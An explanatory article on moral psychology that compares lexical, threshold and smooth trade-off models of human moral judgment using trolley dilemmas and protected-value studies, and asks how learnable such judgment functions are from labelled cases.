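# The shape of human moral judgment and how well it can be learned from examples

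## Moral judgment as a function of a situation's features

People's verdicts on whether an act is morally permissible depend on features of the situation, such as how many lives are at stake, whether the person acting intends the harm, and who suffers it. A *feature* is any describable property of a situation that may affect the verdict. One can therefore treat moral judgment as a mathematical function whose input is the list of features and whose output is a verdict or the probability of one. Such a function is a *judgment function*. People's verdicts may fit a judgment function even if nobody has written it down and they cannot state it themselves.

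Researchers disagree about the shape of this function. One consideration, such as a ban on killing, may always come first, or the ban may hold only until enough lives are at stake. People may instead weigh all the considerations against each other, with weights that may be fixed or vary between settings. Psychologists care about the shape because it is a clue to how people reach moral verdicts. It also matters for predicting those verdicts by computer, because a program has to learn the function from a limited number of examples.

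### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

Much of the evidence comes from *sacrificial dilemmas*, cases in which saving some people requires harming others. The best-known family of these cases began with a comparison the philosopher Philippa Foot made in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. In the other, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people would have the driver steer and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing the man. Foot argued that the driver must injure someone either way and so should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure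 is stricter than the duty to aid.

Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, named the puzzle and, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, added the case of a large man on a footbridge. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander. A driver who does nothing runs five people over, whereas a bystander only lets them die. Thomson thought the bystander was still permitted to turn the trolley, which is hard to reconcile with Foot's explanation. The same article introduced the loop case. Psychologists now use the following versions of the three cases.

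- **Switch.** A runaway boxcar is about to hit five people on the main track. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will hit one person.
- **Loop.** The switch again sends the boxcar towards one person instead of five, but this side track curves back to the main line. The five survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar before it comes round to them.
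- **Footbridge.** The bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large person whose body would slow the boxcar. Pushing that person off the bridge kills him and saves the five.

People accept the act most readily in switch, less in loop and least in footbridge. The same numbers of people die and are saved in all three cases, so the difference must come from something else. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, point to two differences between switch and footbridge. The death is a means of saving the five in footbridge but a foreseen side effect in switch, and only footbridge requires personal force against the victim. Loop requires no such force, and many people find it hard to say whether the death is intended.

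Coding a feature like "means" requires a definition. Under one that Thomson considers, the agent uses the victim as a means if the rescue would fail were the victim to vanish just before the agent acts. Loop and footbridge meet this definition, but switch does not, because the agent could still save the five. Thomson doubted that meeting the definition decides whether an act is permissible, because loop differs from switch only by a bit of extra track, which could hardly make a major difference to what one may do.

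The shape of the judgment function is a descriptive matter. It concerns how people judge, whereas Foot and Thomson wanted to know which acts are permissible and why. Thomson later came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. Whether she was right to change her mind is a question for moral philosophy, and a descriptive account only has to include her verdict among those it explains. People's answers also don't show which moral theory they hold, because the same answer can come from different processes, as the psychologist Paul Conway stresses in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* One person accepts sacrificing one person to save five out of concern for the five, while another, high in psychopathic traits, accepts it because harming someone causes them little distress. A judgment function can fit both people's verdicts without describing the psychological process behind either.

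### Four candidate shapes

In a simplified case, an act kills one person and saves *n* others. The variable *m* is 1 if the death is a means and 0 if it is a side effect, and every other feature is fixed.

A **lexical rule** works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word counts only if the first letters match. One consideration settles the verdict, and lower ones matter only when it is silent or tied. If the first consideration is a ban on using a death as a means and the second is the number of lives, the rule is:

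*verdict = yes if and only if m = 0 and n > 1*

Psychologists call a closely related rule the prominent feature heuristic. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as choosing the option that does better on the most prominent feature that distinguishes the two.

Under a **threshold rule** the prohibition is just as firm until the good at stake passes a set amount, and then it gives way:

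*verdict = yes if and only if n ≥ T(m)*

Here *T*(0) might be 2 and *T*(1) might be 100. If *T*(1) is infinite, the lexical rule comes back.

A **smooth trade-off** has no privileged consideration. Each feature adds to or subtracts from a score *s*, a small change in a feature changes the score a little, and enough of one good can make up for any loss. A simple version is *additive*, meaning that each feature has a fixed weight and the weights sum:

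*s = a·log₂(n) − b − c·m*

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so that going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. A score is not yet an answer, and the usual bridge between them is the *logistic link*, which turns any number into a probability:

*P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))*

where *e* is the constant 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The curve is steepest in the middle, so an extra life matters most when the person is nearly undecided and hardly at all when the case is already clear.

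With **context dependence**, the effect of one feature on the verdict changes with the other features present. The formula looks almost the same, but the weight on lives now depends on *m*:

*s = a(m)·log₂(n) − b − c·m*

Statisticians call this departure from additivity an *interaction*. Cousins and colleagues include interactions in their models by letting the treatment of one feature depend on a chosen set of other features. An empty set allows no interactions, and larger sets make the model more complex.

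The four differ in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Let the threshold for a death used as a means be 100. For the smooth trade-off, let *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4. For context dependence, let *a* be 1 when the death is a side effect and 0.2 when it is a means, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. The table gives the verdict, or the probability of a yes, when the death is a means.

| Rule | 2 saved | 5 saved | 100 saved | 1,000 saved |
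|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | no | no | no | no |
| Threshold | no | no | yes | yes |
| Smooth trade-off | 2% | 6% | 84% | 99% |
| Context dependence | 14% | 18% | 34% | 50% |

At five lives, the number in the classic footbridge case, all four rules make "no" the more likely answer. They disagree only at larger numbers. They differ even less in side-effect cases, where the lexical and threshold rules give "yes" for two or more lives and the other two give identical probabilities of "yes" (50% at two lives, 79% at five and over 99% at a hundred).

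The *boundary*, the set of situations at which the verdict switches or the probability crosses one half, also differs between these rules. In the additive version, using someone as a means subtracts four points, which four doublings of the number saved exactly offset, so the boundary moves from 2 lives to 32. In the context-dependent version, each doubling is worth only a fifth as much when the death is a means, and the boundary is at 1,024 lives. The lexical rule has no boundary here, since no number of lives saved changes the verdict from no to yes.

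These shapes are less distinct than their names suggest. If the smooth trade-off's score is multiplied by ten, the probability of a yes rises from 3% at 25 lives to 96% at 40, which would look like a threshold in any realistic experiment. Variable answers can also be consistent with a strict order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a standard probabilistic model of a fixed ranking, in which the judge must treat violating the higher-ranked of two principles as worse with at least a set probability. In the loosest version that probability is one half, so someone who follows the ranking six times in ten would still fit the model.

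### Verdict, confidence and the share of people who agree

A *verdict* is one person's answer about one case. It is usually a yes or a no, but the evaluation behind it can still change smoothly from case to case. A thermostat switches the heating on at a single temperature, although the room cools gradually. Similarly, if someone's evaluation is a smooth score and they say yes whenever it is above zero, their answers will jump from no to yes at zero because the question allows only two answers.

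Other response formats capture some of what a yes or no leaves out. In an experiment from *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, participants judged the trolley and footbridge cases twice, once with a yes or no and once on a seven-point scale from forbidden (1) through permissible (4) to obligatory (7). A yes doesn't distinguish between permissible and obligatory. Thomson had noticed this difference informally when everybody she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some said that he must.

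*Confidence in Moral Decision-Making*, by Schooler, Okhan and colleagues, defines confidence as the sense of having made the right decision, as distinct from the decision itself. Two people can both say no in the footbridge dilemma but differ greatly in how confident they are. In the first of three studies in *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017), 261 people each answered four dilemmas and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Two of the dilemmas had the usual form, in which the act kills the smaller group to save the larger. The other two reversed the numbers, so that the act would kill five to save one, for example, and both the number of deaths and the ban on harming favored not acting.

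People who said no were less confident in the usual version than in the reversed one, even while holding a complicated pattern of dots in memory, a task meant to occupy deliberate reasoning. This is evidence that they considered the number of lives at stake, even though their verdicts seemed to ignore it. Their verdicts could still follow a lexical rule, since a person can feel the pull of a consideration without letting it affect the verdict.

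*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two possible sources of low confidence, conflict and indifference. Choosing whether to save your mother or 1,000 strangers from a trolley creates conflict, because strong priorities point in opposite directions. Choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag creates indifference, because you have little reason to prefer either. A model that reduces everything to a single score can place both choices near zero and predict that each option is about equally likely, even though the two choices are very different to the person making them.

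The *share of people* who say yes describes a group rather than any one person. In the data of Awad and colleagues, the average share across countries was 81% for switch and 51% for footbridge. The 51% could come from a population split between people who are certain of opposite answers, or from one in which nearly everyone is torn. The logistic link fits either population equally well, so one has to say whose probability *P(yes)* is. Some models try to separate the individual from the group. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used answers to the Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas about self-driving cars, to infer both each individual's preferences and the group's norms.

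### Learning the function from labelled cases

A *labelled case* is a described situation paired with a human verdict on it. For example, the situation might be killing one person as a means to save five, and the verdict "no". Learning a judgment function from such cases means searching a set of candidate functions, the *model class*, for one whose outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The learner is judged by its *generalisation*, which is its accuracy on cases it did not learn from, and it will not generalise if it has only memorised its examples.

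The shape of the human function matters because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent it. Cousins and colleagues give an example from decisions about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A linear model gives each additional dependent the same weight, so it cannot represent that rule however many answers it is trained on. A neural network can approximate the rule, but someone inspecting the network would not find the rule stated there.

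Some human priorities may be impossible to represent as a function of a single case. Flanigan and Si consider a person who wants an automated rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whom to spare in one accident then depends on whom the rule spares in all the others, so a verdict on a single case cannot express this priority.

A very broad model class has the opposite weakness, because many of its members will fit the same labels. This affects both how many labelled cases a learner needs and which ones. Suppose every labelled case involves saving either two or five lives, with the death sometimes a means and sometimes a side effect. The lexical rule and the threshold rule above would give the same labels in all of these cases. If a learner trained on those labels were asked about saving a thousand lives, the data would not favour either yes or no, and its answer would depend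 entirely on the assumptions built into its model class.

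## The view that some rules always come first

A lexical rule against using a death as a means forbids it whether it would save five lives or a thousand. Several traditions in moral philosophy defend prohibitions of this kind. Immanuel Kant thought that human beings are priceless because of their rational nature. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) summarises his view as implying that nobody may enter them into a calculation of costs and benefits. Robert Nozick called such prohibitions *side constraints*, which limit what each person may do rather than setting a goal to promote. Someone under a constraint against murder would not commit one murder to prevent five, as someone whose goal was to minimise murders would.

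Many philosophers think that ordinary people agree. Alan Donagan, in a remark quoted by Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, wrote that the duty always to choose the lesser of two evils outrages common morality. (Others, such as Charles Fried, let a prohibition lapse in a catastrophe, which turns it into a threshold rule.)

One can also defend exceptionless rules without thinking that any act is wrong in itself. According to Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, utilitarian philosophers since Mill have argued that if justified exceptions are rare and hard to recognise, people do better by never making any. For example, most political terrorists believe that they serve the greater good, but in hindsight essentially none of them did, so it is best never to commit terrorism even when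 it seems worth it. A person who accepts this argument gives lexical verdicts for consequentialist reasons.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists found the same kind of refusal when they asked people to put prices on things. Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* reports that people who have to estimate the monetary worth of their children, or of their loyalty to their country, find the question morally offensive as well as confusing. Tetlock and colleagues later defined a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance", which rules out comparison with ordinary goods. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues recount that proposals to exchange such values for money provoked outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm one's own moral standing.

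Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied a similar idea: *protected values*, which people resist trading off, especially against economic goods. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions rather than from concern about outcomes. This would explain why people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. It would also explain why they tend to say that one shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase affects neither the share price nor anyone's behavior.

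Researchers usually test for protected values by asking people about an act such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Anyone who answers that it is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" has a protected value. In a separate question, a dam threatens 20 species. Opening it would save them but kill 2 species downstream, and participants give the largest number of extinctions they would cause to save the 20. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that protected values go with a stronger bias against harmful acts, and that some people would not cause even one extinction. A lexical rule that puts "cause no extinctions" first and the number of surviving species second predicts this refusal.

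Protected values can also make answers more stable. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected values: No omission bias and no framing effects*, varied how they described the choices. The description swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones, as one would expect if a single consideration settles the matter. In the same experiment, protected values went more often with a duty to act than with a ban on acting, so the rule that comes first need not be a prohibition.

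A person's refusal to open the dam doesn't necessarily show that they think some rules always come first. Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, mentions two other possible explanations. People may trust that following rules brings more benefit in the long run, or doubt that the fish upstream would really die.

### An alarm that cannot be outweighed

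Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe a psychological process that could produce such refusals. In their account, the thought of harming someone directly and personally, as in footbridge, triggers a negative emotion that works like an alarm bell. A slower, more deliberate system compares harms and benefits. Switch sets off a weaker alarm, so people reach their verdict by comparing five lives with one.

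Part of their evidence comes from the crying baby dilemma, in which a parent hiding from enemy soldiers must smother a crying child or let the soldiers find and kill the whole group. People take a long time to answer and split about evenly. In difficult cases like this one, approval of the harm was associated with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people override impulses. Greene and colleagues found that monitoring a stream of digits while answering slowed participants' approvals but not their refusals. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex blunts emotion but leaves general intelligence intact. Another team found that six patients with this damage approved of personal harms for the greater good more often than other people did.

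All this fits a competition between two systems, but a strong emotion could just be one consideration that gets a lot of weight. Cushman and Greene went further in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, a paper on why dilemmas resist resolution. They hypothesized that the outputs of the competing systems are *non-negotiable*, meaning that the mind treats them as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Dual process theory (moral psychology)*). If so, people should flip between extreme answers when details of a case change, and compromises should be rare mistakes. This prediction did badly in a later test with dilemmas about war.

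Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not quite give a lexical rule. It implies that one consideration completely overrides the others on each occasion, but not that the same one does so every time. Half of people would smother the baby, so the alarm does not always prevail.

### Orders without scores, and scores that imitate orders

A lexical order can be perfectly consistent and still be impossible to express as a score. Take two features, *x* and *y*, that each vary continuously from 0 to 1. The option with the higher *x* is better, and *y* matters only when the *x* values are exactly equal. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no function *u* can assign a real number to every option so that better options always get higher numbers. The proof is short:

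1. Suppose that such a function exists. At any level of *x*, the option (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0). The numbers between them form an interval that belongs to that level of *x*.
2. At any higher level *x′*, even the worst option, (*x′*, 0), is better than (*x*, 1). Its interval therefore lies entirely above the interval for *x*, and no two intervals overlap.
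3. Every interval contains at least one fraction. Since the intervals don't overlap, each level of *x* has a fraction of its own.
4. One can list all the fractions in a sequence, but Georg Cantor proved that one cannot do this with the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are more levels of *x* than fractions, so the function cannot exist.

This matters for a common argument against absolute values. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who wrote that truly sacred values cannot exist because, by the definition of a utility function, everyone has a price. Debreu's example shows that a person can rank all options consistently without having a utility function. And a utility function need not include a price anyway. Here is one without a price, with *m* (means or not) and *n* (lives saved) as in the previous section:

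*u = −m + n/(n + 1)*

The second term gets closer to 1 as *n* grows but never reaches it, so no number of lives saved makes up for the loss of 1 when the death is a means. Asking people can show whether they would accept such a death if it saved enough lives.

If all the features are yes/no, the difficulty is the reverse, because a weighted sum can copy a lexical rule exactly. Suppose a person ranks three principles, and give them weights of 4, 2 and 1. An option that satisfies only the top principle scores 4, and one that satisfies only the other two scores 3, so the top principle wins. The pattern continues for any number of principles if the weights double at each rank, because each weight is larger by one than all the weights below it together:

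*2ᵏ = (2ᵏ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1) + 1*

The scores then order the options as the ranking does, just as one compares binary numbers from the leftmost digit. A person who never trades and a person who adds up steep weights would agree about every possible case, so even a complete set of labelled cases could not distinguish them.

A graded feature such as the number of lives can separate the two in principle, but only if the experiment tests large enough values. In the previous section's additive example, if the penalty *c* for using a death as a means rises from 4 to 20, the model's answer stays at no until the act saves about two million people, so a test that stopped at a million would appear to show an absolute ban.

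### When the stakes or the wording change

In seven experiments, Baron and Leshner tested whether people who call a value absolute stick to it. In the first, an interviewer read 13 acts to 50 students, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made with child labor. The students called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify each of these acts. They could do so for about half of their absolute values, but withdrew only 10% of all the values they had called absolute.

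The fourth experiment had a control group. Some people had to look for counterexamples to half of the items. Their share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others (46% and 47%). In total, people who had to look for counterexamples withdrew 17 of 51 absolute answers. They kept another 16 even after writing down a counterexample.

The sixth experiment varied the probability of harm. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, kill one in a million of those who ate it, or wipe out a wild plant species. After rating each combination of probabilities, they said whether the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm. Answering yes counted as having a protected value. The table gives the share of cases in which they approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

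| Probability of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who said they would accept no harm had often just accepted a small risk of it. Baron and Leshner argue that if a harm is infinitely bad, so is any chance of it, but they add that people may treat tiny probabilities as zero. The utility function above offers another explanation. A person who weighted its scores by their probabilities would never choose an option that was certain to use a death as a means, but would take a 10% risk of doing so to save one life for sure, since this scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and doing nothing scores 0. An absolute value can therefore allow some risk of a violation and still rule out a certain violation, whatever the benefit.

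The seventh experiment is harder to dismiss because it also varied the amount of harm, from 1 occurrence to 125. People with protected values say that the amount makes no difference, but they were more willing to allow small harms than large ones. Their sensitivity to the amount did not differ significantly from that of people without such values. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits many of the answers, but many people in the first experiment did not change theirs.

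Bartels varied both the stakes and the wording of moral dilemmas. In the first of his three studies, 71 undergraduates responded to 14 dilemmas, each of which had three versions. The standard version put six people at risk unless the participant harmed one of them. A catastrophe version put 20 at risk, and a vivid version added details of the act, such as a baby struggling to breathe. On a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), the average answer was 0.45 for standard, 0.54 for catastrophe and 0.37 for vivid dilemmas. Neither change affects whether the act is a killing, so people who followed a strict ban on killing would answer all three versions the same way. In the catastrophe versions, 48 of the 71 participants were more willing to act, and the other 23 were not. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so some of the shifts in individual averages may reflect differences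 between the dilemmas.

In the other two studies, participants rated officials who either acted or refused to act. For example, an epidemic will kill 600 children, and a vaccine would save them but kill 480 by causing the same disease. One official vaccinates and the other refuses. When 48 students judged one official at a time on an eight-point scale, those who acted got an average rating of 5.39 where the student had no protected value and 4.30 where the student had one. About two months later, 32 of the same students saw both officials side by side and clearly preferred the one who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. If a rule against doing harm had settled the matter for them, the comparison should not have changed their minds.

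The way a question is asked can reverse the effect of a protected value. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students the dam problem and two similar ones. Half the students named the largest harm they would cause, as in Ritov and Baron's experiments, and those with more protected values named smaller harms (a correlation of −0.57). The other half said yes or no to a series of harms, such as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions, and those with more protected values accepted larger harms (a correlation of 0.38).

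Bartels and Medin compare this to selling an heirloom. You may refuse to sell it at any price, but if you do sell, you care more than usual about getting a good price. They suggest that the first question draws attention to whether to do harm at all, while the series makes some trade seem appropriate. Baron instead suggested that people who give extreme answers in the series, refusing every harm or accepting all of them, may just be for or against acting, regardless of the numbers.

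### Who the rule protects

Ten studies by Caviola and colleagues, with 4,662 participants, show that the prohibition on sacrifice depends on the victim. In the first, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy ones, who would otherwise live. The individuals were humans for some participants and pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs for others. Participants rated infecting the 10 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans and between 4.33 and 4.85 for the animals.

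Participants could say how many individuals would have to be saved to justify killing the 10, or that killing them was never right. For humans, 65% said never, while for animals the share ranged from 25% (pigs) to 39% (squirrels). The human figure is good evidence that many people at least describe their rule as absolute. The animal figures are a problem for Kant's explanation, because many people extend the ban to animals that lack the rational nature it is supposed to protect.

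Caviola and colleagues conclude that the constraint is weighted rather than absolute, and weaker for beings that people value less. The average ratings don't quite establish this. They would also be intermediate if each person either had an absolute ban or simply counted lives, and fewer people had the ban for pigs than for humans.

Their third study tried to measure the aversion to harm separately. They gave 113 people two kinds of dilemma, about either humans or pigs. In the first kind the outcome favored the harmful act, and in the second it counted against the act too. The method converts ratings into probabilities of calling the act wrong, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two kinds, and computes two numbers:

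*U = p₂ − p₁*

*D = p₁ / (1 − U)*

*U* is the probability that the outcome settles the answer, and *D* is the probability that an aversion to harm leads to an answer of "wrong" if the outcome has not settled it. *D* was much higher for humans than for pigs, by 1.15 standard deviations, while the difference in *U* was not statistically significant. So the gap between the species came mainly from the aversion to harm. But the formulas assume that one consideration or the other decides each answer, so they can't be used to test whether people weigh the two together.

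### Absolute within narrower limits

Defenders of absolute values can accept most of these findings and say that the experiments tested the wrong rule. As Bartels notes, philosophers usually define their prohibitions narrowly. On some views, flipping the switch does not count as intentional killing. People may likewise state a value more broadly than they mean it. In a survey of Americans cited by Baron and Leshner, 89% believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis appear on public television. These answers are consistent if free speech means having some outlet rather than every outlet.

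Some of the limits show up in the experiments. When people with protected values thought of counterexamples, they mostly thought of trades of like for like, such as giving up some species to save more. A rule against giving up species for money would still allow such a trade. Some people would also destroy a forest to prevent a loss but not to make a gain. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute have in mind a violation of a certain size and probability.

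This reply makes the view more plausible but also changes it, because a ban that applies only above a certain size or probability of harm has a threshold built into it. Its defenders also have to state the limits in advance, because if they redraw them after every counterexample, no experiment could count against the view. One reasonable limit is to ban only the certain and deliberate killing of people who are not already in danger. The vaccine dilemma involves this kind of killing, and about a third of participants still named a number of lives that would justify it.

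## The view that rules give way at a threshold

Someone who would infect ten people to save a million others, but not to save a hundred, follows a threshold rule. The corresponding moral theory is *threshold deontology*. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they lead to the best outcome, and the threshold version adds that such an act becomes permissible once enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in a 1989 article on torture. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes it as the view that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but may, and perhaps must, if enough lives are at stake.

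The view appeals mainly because it fits common reactions to both small and enormous stakes. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson, 2019) compares two cases. Leona, a surgeon, could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Janik could disarm bombs that are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing a bystander who has the detonator inside his body. A strict ban on killing rules out both acts, while counting only the lives saved and lost favors both. Under a threshold rule, Leona's act can be wrong and Janik's permissible.

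Philosophers usually set the threshold high. Thomas Nagel gave fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to justify deliberately killing one innocent person. According to *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (Cook, 2017), Moore thought that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach the threshold for torturing an innocent person. Moore compared the ban to a dam, with bad consequences rising behind it to no effect until they spill over the top. Robert Nozick also pictured the change as sudden.

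The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that it is less clear how one should reason once the threshold has been passed. Suppose a threat to 2,000 people is well past the threshold. One plan kills one innocent person and saves 1,990, and another kills ten and saves all 2,000. Counting lives favors the second plan, which results in one fewer death, but someone who still gives killing extra weight would choose the first.

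### Ratio or difference

A threshold needs a quantity to apply to. If an act saves *S* people and kills *K*, there are two obvious candidates, the saved-to-killed ratio and the difference:

*ratio version: yes if and only if S / K ≥ T*

*difference version: yes if and only if S − K ≥ T*

The classic dilemmas can't distinguish a threshold on the difference between lives saved and lives lost from a threshold on their ratio. When only one person dies, the difference is always one less than the ratio, so any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. The two can give different verdicts when the number of victims varies across dilemmas.

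| Act | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kill 100 to save 200 | 2 | 100 |

A ratio threshold of 1.5 forbids killing 99 to save 100 but allows killing 1 to save 2. No difference threshold can separate these two acts, because both save one life on balance. A difference threshold of 50 allows killing 100 to save 200 but forbids killing 1 to save 2, which no ratio threshold can do. The ratio version requires *T* rescues for each person killed, while the difference version requires a net saving of *T* lives, however many people the act kills.

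In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the ratio of lives saved to lives taken is the more rational choice, because killing 100 to save 200 seems equivalent to a hundred separate trades of one life for two. But a fixed ratio has odd results at the extremes. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, Wonnell (2011) imagines someone who would kill ten innocent people only if it saved at least ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000. Under the same ratio, this person could not kill 10 million people to save the other 7 billion, a ratio of only 700.

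### How approval changes with the numbers

*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested which quantity matters to people. In the first study, 110 people each read one version of a story about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only if one or more bystanders die. They rated whether he should go ahead from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). The researchers treated only ratings above 0 as favoring the plan, so a neutral answer counted as a no.

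| Version | Expected ratio | Average rating | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.04 | 81% |

People rated killing 1 to save 2 much higher than killing 99 to save 100. Both plans save one life on balance, so people cannot have been considering only the net number of lives saved. The yes/no answers are weaker evidence, because only about 27 people saw each version and the gap between 27% and 48% was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 48% runs from 31% to 66%.

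If the groups were otherwise alike, the rise from 27% to 80% means that roughly half of people would reject killing 99 to save 100 but accept killing 1 to save 100. The rise is too large to fit a population in which everyone either refuses all killing or just counts lives. The share in favor would then be the same in every version, because every plan saves more people than it kills. But each person saw only one version, so the study can't show whether anyone's verdict changes at a sharp point.

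Two further studies kept the ratio at 2 and varied the difference, with plans that killed 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 or 100 to save 200. In Study 2a, 135 people read the story about Harry, and 49%, 48% and 59% favored the three plans. In Study 2b, 129 people read about Bob, who can fire a rocket at a missile heading for a house. The explosion will save everyone in the house but kill people in a field below. The shares in favor were 80%, 80% and 77%. Neither study found a significant effect of the difference, but each had only enough participants to detect a fairly large effect, and Ryazanov and colleagues warn that these null results are not very informative on their own. They conclude only that any effect of the difference is much smaller than the effect of the ratio.

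If everyone follows a ratio threshold, the share of people in favor at a given ratio is the share whose threshold is at or below it. About half would then have a threshold of 2 or less in Harry's case, far below Nagel's fifty. Cook argues that a theory with low thresholds doesn't count as deontology because it gives too much weight to consequences. This affects whether to call these participants deontologists, but the judgment function has the same form whether the threshold *T* is 2 or 50.

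It is unclear how many people hold an absolute ban on killing. In the study by Ryazanov and colleagues, only 20% of participants did not favor killing one person to save 100, whereas 65% in the first study by Caviola and colleagues said that no number of lives could justify killing ten people. The results may differ because Caviola and colleagues asked for a general limit, while Ryazanov and colleagues asked about a single plan. Bartels and Medin found that changing the question can even reverse the effect of a protected value, so neither percentage is a reliable count of people with an absolute ban.

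### Risky harms and uncertain rescues

The threshold rule needs an extension for acts with uncertain results. Ryazanov and colleagues multiply each number of lives by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the *S* people would die without the act, and *q* is the probability that the act kills the *K* others, the *expected ratio* is:

*(S × p) / (K × q)*

For example, taking a 1% chance of killing 400 people to save 5 causes 4 expected deaths. The ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is 5 / 4 = 1.25, the same as when killing 4 people for certain to save 5.

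Study 3 used the missile story to test whether people judge such pairs the same way. Each of 616 people judged one case, with an expected ratio of 1.25, 2 or 5 and a probability of harm between 1% and 100%. The shares in favor at the three ratios were 72%, 74% and 88%. At a given expected ratio, the probability of harm made no detectable difference.

Study 4, with 603 people, made the deaths in the field certain and varied the probability that the missile would hit the house. This time probability mattered a lot. Overall, 84% favored firing the rocket when the missile was certain to hit, but only 40% did when it had a 1% chance of hitting a proportionally larger group. The table gives the share in favor for the most extreme cases in both studies.

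| Case | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3: 1% chance of harm | 78% | 80% | 92% |
| Study 3: harm certain | 64% | 80% | 86% |
| Study 4: 1% chance of a hit | 27% | 50% | 44% |
| Study 4: hit certain | 72% | 87% | 93% |

When both the harm and the hit are certain, the two studies describe essentially the same case, yet their results differ by seven or eight percentage points. With about 40 people per case, differences of this size are expected by chance. The effect of an uncertain hit is far larger. A rule based only on the expected ratio can't explain it either, because 72% would kill 4 people to save 5 from certain death, but only 44% would kill 1 person to remove a 1% chance of 500 deaths, even though the expected ratio is four times as high in the second case.

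Ryazanov and colleagues compare this to people's preference for a sure gain over a gamble with the same average payoff. They also offer a moral explanation, that if the duty to help is looser than the duty not to kill, people may be free to prefer a certain rescue to a small reduction in many people's risk. A threshold deontologist could build this preference into the rule. Nagel, for instance, would keep to a prohibition unless the reasons for breaking it were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". A missile with a 1% chance of hitting doesn't meet that condition, because the person in the field would almost always die without anyone being saved.

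The lack of an effect in Study 3 suggests that people do not treat a killing that is certain as worse than a small risk of many deaths. But the people in the field die as a side effect of the explosion, so the result is little evidence for or against a ban on using a certain death as a means.

### What is left of the rule past the threshold

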